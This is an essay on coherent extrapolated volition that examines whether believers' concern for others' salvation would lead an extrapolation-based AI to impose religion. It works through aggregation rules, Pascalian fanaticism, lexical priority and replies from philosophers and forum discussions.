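# Eternal Stakes in an Extrapolated Human Volition: Would Believers' Concern for Souls Override Everything Else?

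## What an extrapolated volition is and what it means to have eternal stakes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what an extremely powerful artificial intelligence should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had grown up farther together. It would act on those wishes where they agree, rather than take orders or apply a moral code written by its programmers. The proposal assumes that somebody can build such an AI and make it pursue a chosen goal, and does not address how to do so.

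The calculation includes the wishes of everyone now alive, including religious people. Some of them believe that what happens to a person after death matters more than anything that can happen before it. Suppose a woman is an exclusivist, meaning she believes that only followers of one faith reach salvation. Her neighbours follow other religions or none, so she is sure they face hell. They want long and healthy lives and would like her to leave them alone. An AI extrapolates her wishes together with theirs. If she still believes in hell after the extrapolation, no earthly good the neighbours want seems large enough to outweigh what she wants for them. Whether the AI would convert them all, by force if persuasion failed, depends on how extrapolation affects her wish, how the AI combines it with the others' wishes, and what exactly she wanted in the first place.

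### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky begins with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. His decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because that box holds the diamond he wants. The step from decision to volition is so short here that people hardly notice it. The step is longer if Fred comes from a remote people who have never heard of artificial intelligence and somebody asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. He would need years of study to answer, and the present Fred might not recognise the man he would become.

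Extrapolation turns a person's present wishes into the wishes they would have under improved conditions, and the paper names four improvements. "Knew more" is the diamond case, where we consider what the person would ask for if given the true facts. "Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way, and prefer it, after another week's thought.

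"Were more the people we wished we were" lets a person's own standards count against his impulses. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The last improvement, "had grown up farther together", brings in other people. The AI should model how people would change by living and arguing with one another, rather than how each would change alone. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to capture the social forces that make people kinder.

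All four bear on the woman and her neighbours. If she knew more, she might learn whether there is a hell, and if she thought longer, she might find that her creed implies less, or more, than she supposed. The effect of her wish to be a better person is harder to predict, because it depends on her own ideal. Fred's ideal self is gentle, but hers may be a patient friend to unbelievers or a woman of stronger faith who no longer lets politeness keep her from doing what she thinks right.

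Yudkowsky adds some terms for how far to trust such a result. Spread is unpredictability, when the extrapolation yields many possible wishes and no way to choose among them. Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant at finding box A empty. A believer is muddled in the same way if she refuses to consider that her creed might be wrong, yet would be appalled to learn that she had harmed her neighbours for nothing. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree; at medium distance she would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious; at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium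 distance.

Finally, coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, provided those wishes are free of muddle and spread and face no strong disagreement. There may be no coherence, and Yudkowsky accepts "humanity wants nothing in particular" as a possible answer. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests that coherence could fail on some questions and hold on others. Nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips but disagree on pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. The present question is roughly whether people's extrapolated wishes about religion would agree, as they might about paperclips, or differ, as they might about pizza toppings.

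The answer matters even more because Yudkowsky came to regard CEV as a starting procedure whose first output might be its own replacement. He lists a constitution and a god among the possible results of extrapolating humanity's wishes. The woman's wish could therefore affect the rules under which everyone lives afterwards, not only what happens in her street.

### One person's wishes and everybody's decision

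Everything so far except coherence concerns a single mind. Arbital gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, there is none in the refrigerator, and you bring lemonade because that is what the friend would have asked for after looking inside. If two friends want juice and you can carry only one kind, even a perfect understanding of each friend does not settle which to bring. You might look for a juice that both like, or one that the first likes and the second does not mind, or toss a coin. You need a combination rule, which turns many extrapolated wishes into one decision. Candidates include adding up strengths of preference, voting, bargaining and requiring agreement.

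The same wishes can lead to different outcomes depending on the rule the AI uses to combine them. Suppose that after extrapolation the woman still wants her nine neighbours converted and values this at a million units, while each neighbour values staying as he is at ten. If the AI adds up the units, conversion wins by a million to ninety. If it gives each person one vote, conversion loses by nine to one. If it requires agreement, it does nothing about religion. If the ten of them bargain, the result depends on what each would get if the talks failed. Unlike the other rules, addition must also assume that one of her units is worth as much as one of theirs, and nothing in her mind or theirs determines how the units compare.

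The argument that CEV must end in theocracy because hell is infinitely bad assumes that people's wishes are added together and that the strength of a wish has no upper limit. The reply that the other nine would outvote her is also inadequate, because it leaves open whether she would still want compulsion and what would happen in a street where most people shared her view. Yudkowsky's coherence test is itself a rule for combining wishes, and it weighs their strength as well as their number, which could help a zealous minority or the people who strongly object to it.

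It may also matter whether people's wishes are extrapolated before or after they are combined. A short online essay, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare. An observer could learn little from their doctrines about how they behave in daily life, where any of them may be rude or kind, but could learn nearly everything about how each would redesign the universe with complete power. One person's paradise would be close to hell for the others. Extrapolating people toward their ideals makes these plans more prominent, so the essay concludes that more extrapolation makes agreement harder, and that it would be better to combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. Yudkowsky had expected extrapolation to make agreement easier, because he thought many quarrels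 rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning that it would correct. Both views are supported only by examples. Religion is an awkward case for both, since a quarrel over hell is partly about a fact and partly about what kind of world would be worth having.

### How large the stakes are

Salvation stakes are the value a believer puts on people's eternal fate, or on correct worship, when she holds that this value exceeds that of any earthly good. "Exceeds" can mean several things. To compare them, suppose that some act would save a neighbour from hell with probability p, but at an earthly loss c, such as the loss of the neighbour's freedom to live as he likes. The standard way to weigh such an act is by expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the products. If V is the value of saving him, the act is worth the loss when p × V is greater than c.

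V may be very large but finite, in which case the woman's choice depends on the actual values and probabilities. If she values her neighbour's salvation a million times as much as what the act would sacrifice, she will favour the act whenever its chance of saving him is better than one in a million. If extrapolation convinces her that the chance is one in a billion, she will leave him alone. But a finite V offers less protection than it seems to, because it can still be large enough to outweigh a very small chance. Pascal's Wager, a seventeenth-century argument, holds that anyone who gives God's existence any chance at all should bet on it, since the reward is infinite. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by the philosophers Hájek and Jackson, points out that the argument does not need an infinite reward. Its audience is a finite number of people, one of whom assigns the smallest positive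 probability to God, and a finite reward that is large enough for that person is large enough for all the others.

Her measure of value may instead be unbounded, meaning that every outcome has a finite value, but for each there is another that is better or worse by any chosen amount. Suppose she counts each year of torment as exactly as bad as the year before. Then even at a chance of one in a billion, some length of torment would justify the act. For a believer who thinks the badness of torment levels off toward a ceiling B, no length of torment would justify the act once p falls below c/B.

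If V is infinite, the size of p stops mattering, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity. Hájek and Jackson call this the "swamping effect". For a missionary, warning a neighbour has infinite expected value, but so does tossing a coin to decide whether to warn him, or warning him only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. A believer who reasons this way cannot say why a good plan for saving people is better than a poor one. Some philosophers therefore prefer infinite quantities that shrink when multiplied by a fraction, so that a nine-in-ten chance of salvation is worth more than a one-in-ten chance.

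A believer may also refuse to measure salvation and earthly goods on one scale. Under lexical priority, any gain in the higher value beats every possible gain in the lower one, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter before their second. If two plans for her town offer equal prospects for souls, she picks the one that makes the town healthier. If one plan offers slightly better prospects for souls but comes with a famine, she picks that plan. She never assigns a number to V, which is a problem for a rule that adds values together. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if someone prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between C and A is exactly as good to her as B. Hájek and Jackson show how infinite salvation breaks this assumption. Let C be salvation, B one dollar and A nothing. The believer prefers the gamble to the dollar however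 small the chance of salvation, but switches to the dollar when the chance is zero. Lexical priority produces the same jump. To add her wishes to other people's, an AI would first have to assign her a finite exchange rate that she rejects.

### Whose fate, and why she wants it

In most discussions of Pascal's wager, the soul at stake belongs to the person choosing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* gives the chooser's payoffs in a table. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward and the unbeliever suffers an infinite punishment. If not, the believer gets 250 units of earthly happiness and the unbeliever gets 200. (Hájek and Jackson doubt that Pascal meant the punishment to be infinite, since he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect.) A man concerned only with his own soul might ask a powerful AI for a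 quiet place to pray, and his neighbours would not have to change anything, unless he also believes that God will hold him to account for their souls.

The woman's concern is for other people's souls, so only something that happens in their lives can satisfy it. Concern for the honour due to God is different again. Imagine a man who thinks that the shrine across the road insults God, whatever becomes of those who worship there. Force can serve his wish much more directly than the woman's, because he would have what he wanted if the worshippers closed the shrine out of fear, while she would have gained nothing if her creed requires sincere faith.

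It also matters whether a person wants the religious outcome because of a belief about the afterlife or for its own sake. A woman who wants her neighbours converted so that they escape the fire is in Fred's position, with conversion as her box A and safety as the diamond. If she learned that there is no fire, she would lose her reason for converting them. A man who wants all of humanity to worship because he finds such a world fitting is not relying on a factual belief that could turn out to be wrong. The first kind of wish can become the second over a lifetime, as Yudkowsky's story about Fred shows. Fred's hope of becoming a being who hates nobody began in the mythology of his people, and Yudkowsky supposes that it grows stronger over the years even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth. Fred's wish is a kind one, but a wish to see others worship correctly might also outlast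 the myth it came from.

### Persuading, forcing and punishing

A believer who wants her neighbours saved may favour proselytism or enforcement. Proselytism is the attempt to convert others by persuasion that they are free to refuse. Enforcement uses force, penalties or control of people's surroundings to secure belief or worship. Control of surroundings deserves attention when a powerful AI is involved, because the AI could secure belief without threats by quietly arranging which books and friends come a person's way.

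Yudkowsky thinks, as most people would, that one person should not override another's considered refusal. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", others should accept his answer, because people are bad at guessing one another's deeper wishes and too fond of meddling for another's good. Yudkowsky does not apply this ban to machines. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish, then granted it when Fred angrily insisted, would be no help to him at all. The ban therefore rests on human weakness, and an AI that could extrapolate reliably would not automatically be bound by it. Any protection for the neighbours' refusal has to come from the content of people's extrapolated wishes or from the rule that combines them.

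Wanting people saved also differs from wanting them punished, although both wishes may come with the same doctrine of hell. The woman would like hell to be empty, and learning that it doesn't exist would be the best news of her life. A note added to Arbital in 2023 discusses people who would prefer to create hell for everyone but themselves, as a real preference and not a bargaining threat. If they learned that there was no hell, they might ask the AI to build one.

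The word "fanaticism" has two unrelated senses in this debate. In decision theory, it is the view that for any tiny probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain (Wilkinson 2022, *In Defense of Fanaticism*). Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life from malaria or fund research that has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the far future. Multiplying values by probabilities favours the research even at odds of one in 10<sup>100</sup>. This report uses the name Pascalian fanaticism for the view. Someone whose utility has an upper limit avoids it for the same reason as the believer whose horror at hell levels off.

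A person can also arrive there by steps that each look sensible. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of trades, each of which makes a happy life ten times longer but lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a per cent. After some 50,000 trades, that chance is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>. The trader has given up a better than 99 in 100 chance of living ten billion years, and will almost certainly die soon. Philosophers have not settled whether rejecting the view is worse than accepting it. Wilkinson accepts it, while Hájek and Jackson consider the question open.

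Ideological fanaticism combines dogmatic certainty with hatred of outsiders and a readiness to use any means against them. It does not depend on tiny probabilities, because the ideological fanatic has no doubts. A Pascalian fanatic may be full of doubt, hate nobody and do nothing worse than give her savings to a charity that is very unlikely to succeed. The woman in the street need not be either kind of fanatic. While she is sure of hell, she is acting on what she takes to be a near certainty, and she bears her neighbours no ill will. She would become a Pascalian fanatic if extrapolation reduced her confidence in hell to one in a billion and she still put that chance ahead of every certain good her neighbours have.

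## The view that eternal stakes would outweigh everything else

The bleakest answer to the question about the woman and her neighbours is that her wish would win, and that the AI would impose her faith whatever this cost everyone else. The case for that answer has four premises:

1. Some people hold salvation stakes, whether in other people's eternal fate or in correct worship.
2. Extrapolation keeps those stakes. People who knew more and thought longer would still believe in hell, or would still want the whole world to worship.
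3. Extrapolation also removes the inattention, weakness of will and social conformity that now keep most believers moderate.
4. The combination rule counts how strongly people want something as well as how many of them want it.

If all four claims are true, the stakes decide everything. The claim about moderation is the least familiar, and the argument depends heavily on it. Belief in hell is common, but very few believers force anyone to do anything. If their mildness comes from failings that extrapolation corrects, their present behaviour is a poor guide to what they would want after extrapolation.

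### A hundred people, ten of them exclusivists

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 10 are exclusivist believers. An AI adds up the value each person puts on each outcome and can choose between two policies. Liberty leaves everyone alone and is worth 10 units to each person. Enforcement makes the 90 others miserable, at minus 90 units each, and leaves the believers at 10 each. The believers think enforcement also saves five more souls than liberty does, and each believer values each of those souls at V.

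| | Liberty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 others | 90 × 10 = 900 | 90 × (−90) = −8,100 |
| The 10 believers' own lives | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| The five souls, as the believers value them | 0 | 10 × 5 × V = 50V |
| Total | 1,000 | 50V − 8,000 |

Enforcement has the higher total once V exceeds 180, meaning that a believer values a neighbour's salvation more than eighteen times as much as liberty. That ratio seems modest for someone who thinks the alternative to salvation is endless torment.

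Some of the weight on her side comes from counting each soul ten times, once for every believer who cares about it. If the AI counted each soul only once, it would choose enforcement only if V exceeded 1,800. Doubt also raises the threshold. If the believers give enforcement only a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the five, V must exceed 180,000. These changes don't prevent enforcement if V can grow without limit, as it does for a believer whose horror at hell never levels off.

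The believers' share of the population then stops mattering. With one exclusivist among the 100 and five souls still at stake, enforcement wins once V exceeds 1,980. A larger population need not dilute her influence either, because every additional person who would suffer under enforcement is also someone she hopes to save. In the example, each of the others loses 100 units under enforcement, and one in eighteen of them is saved. If those rates stay the same as the population grows, a lone believer among eight billion people would prevail once V/18 exceeds 100, or V exceeds 1,800.

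Lexical priority produces the same result without any V. If the AI adopted such a believer's ranking, it would choose enforcement if that saved even one more soul or slightly improved one soul's chances, regardless of the 8,100 units of misery. (Setting V to infinity would not be equivalent, because of the swamping effect.) Only an opposing wish of the same rank, such as that of a rival faith, could counter the believer's.

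All of this assumes that the AI adds up people's wishes. Yudkowsky's coherence test is not simple addition, but it does take the strength of wishes into account. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also gives more weight to wishes that rest on stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. An exclusivist who has studied her creed all her life may have a more settled philosophy than neighbours who have hardly thought about religion.

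But Yudkowsky's example does not go far enough to support the argument. The 60 per cent in it care little and contradict themselves, while the 90 people facing enforcement would lose a great deal and know exactly what they objected to. The 10 per cent are also resisting something rather than imposing a plan of their own. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, which offers a starting point for anyone who expects the combination rule to restrain the believers.

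### Who holds such stakes

People who work on AI have paid little attention to beliefs about the afterlife, according to *The religion problem in AI alignment* (2022), a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good. Its author, a self-described atheist, reports that 86 per cent of effective altruists in a 2019 survey were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious. He found the words "religion" or "religious" in fewer than a dozen of the forum's thousands of posts. Yet over 80 per cent of people are religious to some degree, including about 2.4 billion Christians and 1.8 billion Muslims. When researchers discuss teaching human values to an AI, he writes, they tend to mention staying alive, getting a pizza delivered or not breaking a vase. In his view, a very devout Christian or Muslim would think that nothing an AI could do in this life mattered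 even a trillionth as much as reaching heaven. An AI also could not learn how to get people there by observing results, since no data come back after people die.

If the 10 units that liberty is worth were a trillionth of the value of heaven, V would be ten trillion, and enforcement would win even if the believers gave it only a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the five. But the author is guessing at what devout people think, and he admits that his understanding of religion is superficial. He also describes a believer's hopes for her own soul, while the argument needs her to feel as strongly about other people's. A devout Christian who replied to him said that the afterlife was relatively unimportant to her and that glorifying God on earth mattered most. She cited a 2021 Pew Research Center poll in which, by her account, only 44 per cent of American Christians believed that people who do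 not believe in God cannot go to heaven. That is still a great many people, and the premise requires only some. The poll does not show how many of them would rank a stranger's salvation above every earthly good, which would take evidence about what believers want.

Another commenter thought that taking religion into account would change nothing in alignment research, most of which tries to understand and control what happens inside AI systems, regardless of what people value. He added that approaches like CEV should be the best available no matter how religious people are. The post's author replied that CEV depends on a good deal of common ground, and that it might not prevent human extinction if some people, such as fundamentalists longing for the end of the world, wanted humanity to end. Neither said how CEV should weigh a few very strong wishes against many weaker ones, which is the problem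 at issue here.

The same forum has a post called "S-risk for Christians", whose title presents hell as an s-risk, the movement's term for a risk of suffering on a vast scale. The post is not good evidence that Christians reason this way, because EA Forum's *April Fools' Day*, a page that collects the forum's hoaxes and jokes, lists it under the date 31 March 2024.

Eric Sampson makes a serious argument for a similar conclusion in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* (2025). He argues that secular people who give money to prevent disasters such as engineered pandemics should worry at least as much about "religious catastrophe", in which trillions of people go to hell for rejecting the true God or religion. His argument requires only that they cannot justifiably be certain that there is no hell. As one sign that the chance is not negligible, he notes that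 about 19 per cent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted theism or leaned towards it. If a third of those believe in hell, so do about 6 per cent of professional philosophers, whom he considers one of the most sceptical groups on the planet. A commenter pointed out that a sceptical profession may contain a minority who are no more sceptical than anyone else.

If Sampson is right, extrapolation could increase the number of people who care about salvation, because some who now don't would come to care if they thought longer. He wants his readers to fund each religion's missionaries in proportion to how probable the religion is, but he doesn't call for enforcement. The figures in the table also assume a believer who thinks that force would save people whom persuasion would not. If she thinks that forced worship saves nobody, enforcement gains no souls and loses by 9,000 units,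 however large V is.

### Whether the stakes would survive extrapolation

Extrapolation might remove believers' concern for souls, since people who knew more might learn that there is no hell. But Yudkowsky's definition also requires that wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before the AI works out what a person would want, it works out which of their desires and traits they would want it to take into account. A believer who regards doubt as a temptation might want the AI to leave out her doubts and keep her faith. This step comes early in the procedure, but Yudkowsky does not say how much she would know at that point.

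She may also have her own view of what it means to think well. In the discussion under *The religion problem in AI alignment*, Wei Dai suggested that an AI might encourage people to reason better until they gave up false religious beliefs and the values based on them. He conceded that nobody yet understands what good reasoning is. The post's author replied that religious people might prefer faith to reason and revelation to observation. If they did, an instruction to improve their thinking would not specify what counts as an improvement. Wei Dai worried that an AI would detect that people value faith and lock them into their current beliefs.

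There may, however, be less belief to preserve than it seems. The philosopher Georges Rey suggests in *Meta-atheism* (2009) that many Western adults who know some science and sincerely say they believe in God are deceiving themselves, and at some level think the claim is false. An extrapolation that cured their self-deception would also remove the stakes. Rey presents this as a hypothesis he cannot prove, and he limits it to his own culture. The more general reply, that fuller knowledge would remove the stakes, does not depend on Rey's hypothesis. It needs only a fact about hell that a well-informed believer would accept, and it is weakest against the man who values the world's worship for its own sake.

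### How consistency could make a mild believer extreme

Suppose the stakes do survive. The woman thinks her neighbours are headed for endless torment, yet she brings them soup when they are ill and chats about the weather. She would break down the door if their house were on fire. Perhaps she seldom thinks about hell, or lacks the resolve to act on what she believes, or behaves as everyone else in her church does.

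John Stuart Mill noticed this kind of gap in the nineteenth century. In a passage that Rey quotes, Mill says that scarcely one Christian in a thousand tests his conduct by the New Testament. The rest follow the custom of their nation, class or church. Mill thinks they sincerely believe the doctrines, but only "up to the point to which it is usual to act upon them", and he considers such belief dead.

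*Reason as memetic immune disorder*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, bases a theory of radicalisation on similar observations. It compares religious ideas to viruses and a religious community's habits to antibodies. People who grow up with a religion learn to explain away or forget its inconvenient parts, and the community tacitly agrees on which commandments its members may ignore. These habits are often illogical, so someone who tries to make her beliefs consistent may drop the habits and keep the doctrine they had made harmless.

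Extrapolation might do the same to the woman. Thinking longer would lead her to consequences of the doctrine, including some for her neighbours that she had never considered. If she wished for a firmer faith, becoming more the person she wished she were would give her the resolve she lacks. A powerful AI would remove another restraint, because she would not need the strength to compel anyone herself.

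The essay's evidence for its theory is mostly anecdotal. Its author claims that people who convert after about the age of 20 are generally more zealous than those born into a faith, and recalls missionaries' stories about new converts in remote places who read the Bible for the first time, then refused to be taught by women or decided that the whole village must confess its sins to one another. A commenter objected that conversion is voluntary and fairly drastic, so people who convert are likely to be zealous already. The village converts also lacked a community that had learned which verses to pass over, and they had not become better reasoners than the missionaries. Their stories are therefore better evidence that communities restrain belief than that reason removes those restraints.

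The essay also cites a study of 75 Muslim terrorists, over half of whom had attended a Western college and only 9 per cent a religious school. The essay's author infers that they had picked up a Western habit of following beliefs to their logical conclusions and applied it to the Koran. But studying abroad could have affected them in other ways, such as by making them isolated or resentful, and people able to organise an attack abroad may already be better educated than average.

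Even if the theory is right about individuals, extrapolation might leave some of the restraints in place. People in Yudkowsky's extrapolation grow up together, so a believer would still have fellow worshippers who thought her plans monstrous, and neighbours who could tell her so. But Yudkowsky allows that the AI might disregard some social influences as not worth extrapolating. The AI would then have to decide whether a congregation's tacit agreement to leave unbelievers in peace is mere conformity or something its members have learned from living with other people.

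Consistency can also make people more extreme in ways that don't involve force. The essay gives the example of Americans who professed that all people are equal but long kept slaves and denied women the vote. Their blind spots kept them from acting on a belief that most people now wish they had acted on sooner. A commenter adds a secular example. Many people say that a distant farmer's life is worth as much as their own, but the founders of the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's paper, struck others as very odd when they tried to act on this idea. The maxims that Mill lists include loving one's neighbour, not judging others and giving one's possessions to the poor. A Christian who followed all of these would be extreme, but she would be more likely to give away her own property than to seize someone else's.

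If the pessimistic argument is right, Christians who join effective altruism, a movement devoted to comparing good causes, should be comparing those causes from a Christian point of view. Yet in *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of the book *All The Lives You Can Change*, the reviewer kept wishing for a rigorous ranking of this kind, on the grounds that many of the movement's assumptions would be mistaken if an all-good God governs the universe. Perhaps these believers have not yet been consistent enough, or perhaps consistency would not lead them to enforcement.

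The answer depends on whether the woman's restraint is a weakness or a conviction. On this argument, her reluctance to force her neighbours is a weakness that a better version of her would overcome. But the essay's own advice counts against that reading, since it recommends treating repulsion at one's conclusions as a warning that the reasoning has gone wrong. If respect for her neighbours' refusal is one of her convictions, and perhaps part of her creed, an extrapolation that made her more consistent would have to reconcile her fear of hell with it. People who think reflective believers would not force anyone expect the conviction to prevail.

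## The view that fuller knowledge would remove the stakes

The pessimistic argument works only if the woman would still fear for her neighbours after extrapolation, when she would know far more than she does now. But whether hell exists is a question of fact, like which box holds the diamond. If she knew the answer, her quarrel with her neighbours might disappear.

If there is no hell, the woman's extrapolated self would know this and would have no reason left to force her neighbours to convert. She would still want them to be safe and well, which they also want. Fred likewise keeps his kind wish after he stops believing in celestial beings.

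Suppose instead that hell is real. The neighbours' extrapolated selves would know this too, and if conversion were the way to escape endless torment, they would want to convert. Yudkowsky makes this point about the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an imaginary scripture from horror fiction. He tells their devotees "you're covered" if the Manuscripts truly are the source of all goodness and light. The programmers would not need to write the scripture into the AI, because people who knew the truth would want what it teaches.

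On this view, a believer who is right loses nothing by accepting extrapolation, but people could still face conversion. If hell is real, the AI might convert even those who now refuse, because their extrapolated selves would want it to. Extrapolation would protect people from an AI that sacrifices everyone's freedom to avert a danger that does not exist.

Even if the doctrine is true, people might know that it is and not care. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will agree about what is good, notes that on some philosophical accounts a person can believe that an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. A neighbour might learn that God exists and demands worship, and still decline to worship. This hardly affects the woman's hopes, since fear of torment would move almost anyone. It matters more to the man who objects to the shrine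 across the road, because he wants God honoured and cannot assume that well-informed people would want the same.

### Advice between enemies

People often ask Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, and his answer contains his fullest argument that believers could accept the procedure. He first replies that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as careless programmers who told an AI to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. He then imagines terrorists skilled enough to avoid such accidents. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men. But they have studied decision theory, they know that they are not wise, and they dread building something that would horrify future Muslim scholars.

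One of the terrorists asks what advice would stop even an atheistic American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were writing the AI, and says they should follow that advice themselves, since they too are sinners. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and follow it. Others answer that an atheist would never take this advice, and might misread the book if he did. They say they need advice that would rescue people from deep errors they do not know they are making, and that they could persuade the atheist to accept it by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too. Someone objects that he would only build an AI to crush Islam. The reply is that they must imagine a man as cautious as themselves, because a careless one would just fill the solar system with American music videos.

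Yudkowsky then takes the atheist's part. He asks what he would tell the terrorists, and resolves to follow the same advice. He thinks they would tell him not to trust the person he happens to be now, but to extrapolate his own wishes in the four ways that CEV requires. They would still fear that his mistakes had marked him too deeply, so they would have him include everyone else in the world. (They would prefer to include only Muslims, but he would never agree to that.)

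Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which allows for long education and argument. They expect everyone would have accepted Islam by then. Neither side knows what to say about incomprehensible long-distance wishes, so both leave that question to people's medium-distance wishes.

His advice to the terrorists includes a stern warning not to check whether humanity has followed the way of Islam. The same restraint applies to him. He would like people to have inalienable rights, but he thinks writing a bill of rights into the AI would amount to taking over the world, and that the terrorists would sharply remind him of this.

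Each side can accept the procedure because each expects the result to support its own view. The terrorists expect well-informed people to be Muslims, and the atheist does not. At least one side is wrong, but neither has to concede this in advance. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his estimate into an AI, and both would reject a compromise figure. But they could agree on an AI that weighs evidence by probability theory and favours simple explanations, then let it work out the mass.

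Arbital adds that such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals one. Safety might require what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person who sees the predicted outcome and can approve or stop it but not change it. He would rather the terrorists kept imagining that Islam would triumph than learned that everyone would end up an atheist, because knowing this would tempt them to interfere. The agreement may therefore last only while they do not know the result, and people who think souls are at stake have an unusually strong motive to find it out.

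Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, retell the story and object that it treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power to think, or impulses that a person's best self would reject. They reply that there is no single correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. Communities have "epistemic norms", rules about which kinds of argument can justify a belief, and many distrust any decision that depends on a long chain of hypotheticals, since it can conceal self-serving reasoning. The story requires such a chain, because fundamentalists have to reason about an atheist who is reasoning about them.

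Their retelling goes further than the original. They write that the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, whereas Yudkowsky's characters agree on a procedure and expect opposite results from it. Yudkowsky also says he does not know whether cautious projects of this kind would have anything left to fight over. But the criticism applies to the original too. His characters agree because he chose terrorists who have studied probability, fear their own errors and will ask what an unbeliever could accept. A devout person might reject all of that. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an online essay by an author who favours such procedures, reports that many people hear proposals like CEV as just another competing political plan. A believer who does not share the terrorists' assumptions could fairly describe CEV that way.

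### What an exclusivist would risk

Suppose the woman is about to switch on an AI and can choose whether it follows CEV or imposes her faith directly. If she puts salvation above every earthly good, any doubt about CEV may seem to be a reason to refuse it, because she believes she already has the truth the AI would be looking for.

But her own plan could fail too. She might belong to the wrong sect or misread her scripture, as the terrorists feared the atheist would, or force might not produce the faith that saves. So she has to compare the two plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she is 90 per cent confident in her faith. If it is true, she thinks CEV has a 95 per cent chance of recognising it and saving her neighbours, while direct imposition has a 99 per cent chance of saving them. Imposition then improves their prospects by 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.95), or 0.036. She will choose it if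 their salvation is worth more than about 28 times what they would lose by being forced, as it certainly is for someone who believes their eternal fate is at stake. But if she gives imposition only a 90 per cent chance of working, CEV offers her neighbours a better chance of salvation, however high the stakes.

The chance that a rival faith is true also counts in favour of CEV. Suppose she gives a 5 per cent chance to another exclusivist religion, and thinks CEV would be just as likely to recognise that one. If that religion were true, imposing her own creed would save nobody. CEV's chance of saving her neighbours is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3 per cent. Imposition's chance is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 per cent, even if it is still 99 per cent likely to work. On these figures, someone who gave lexical priority to salvation would choose CEV, however small the difference.

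High stakes therefore make a believer refuse only if she trusts the procedure less than she trusts herself. A fanatic, who has no doubts, would refuse. A humbler believer might also refuse if she thinks an AI that knew everything else would still overlook the true faith.

Few believers will build such an AI and face this choice. The rest can only try to persuade whoever does. Arbital argues that someone who wants the AI to follow her volition alone has little argument to offer third parties, because she would have to convince them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than anyone else's are. The woman could make this case to her congregation, but not to her neighbours.

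### Whose evidence counts

Fred can open the boxes to check what is inside, but nobody can look into hell and report back, so what an extrapolated believer "knows" about it depends on how someone has weighed the evidence. In Arbital's later wording, people would know "everything the AI knew", which makes the AI's standard of evidence decisive. The woman counts scripture and her experience of prayer as sources of knowledge. An AI that favoured simple explanations might count them only as facts about a book and a brain, and she could complain that its programmers had decided against her before the extrapolation began.

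In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) generalize this complaint. They call the idea that rational people would agree under ideal conditions the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which a mathematician can replace with another and still have a consistent geometry. They reject the axiom even for questions of fact, because they think standards of evidence vary between cultures as other norms do. Christians hold that each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it, so the two disagree about what a human being is.

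Leibo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. That research can only have studied real people who had learned slightly more, so it is weak evidence about whether people would still disagree if they knew everything an AI could find out. Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, but they still separate disputes that better information might resolve from those rooted in incompatible worldviews. The believer and her critic would disagree about which kind their dispute over hell is.

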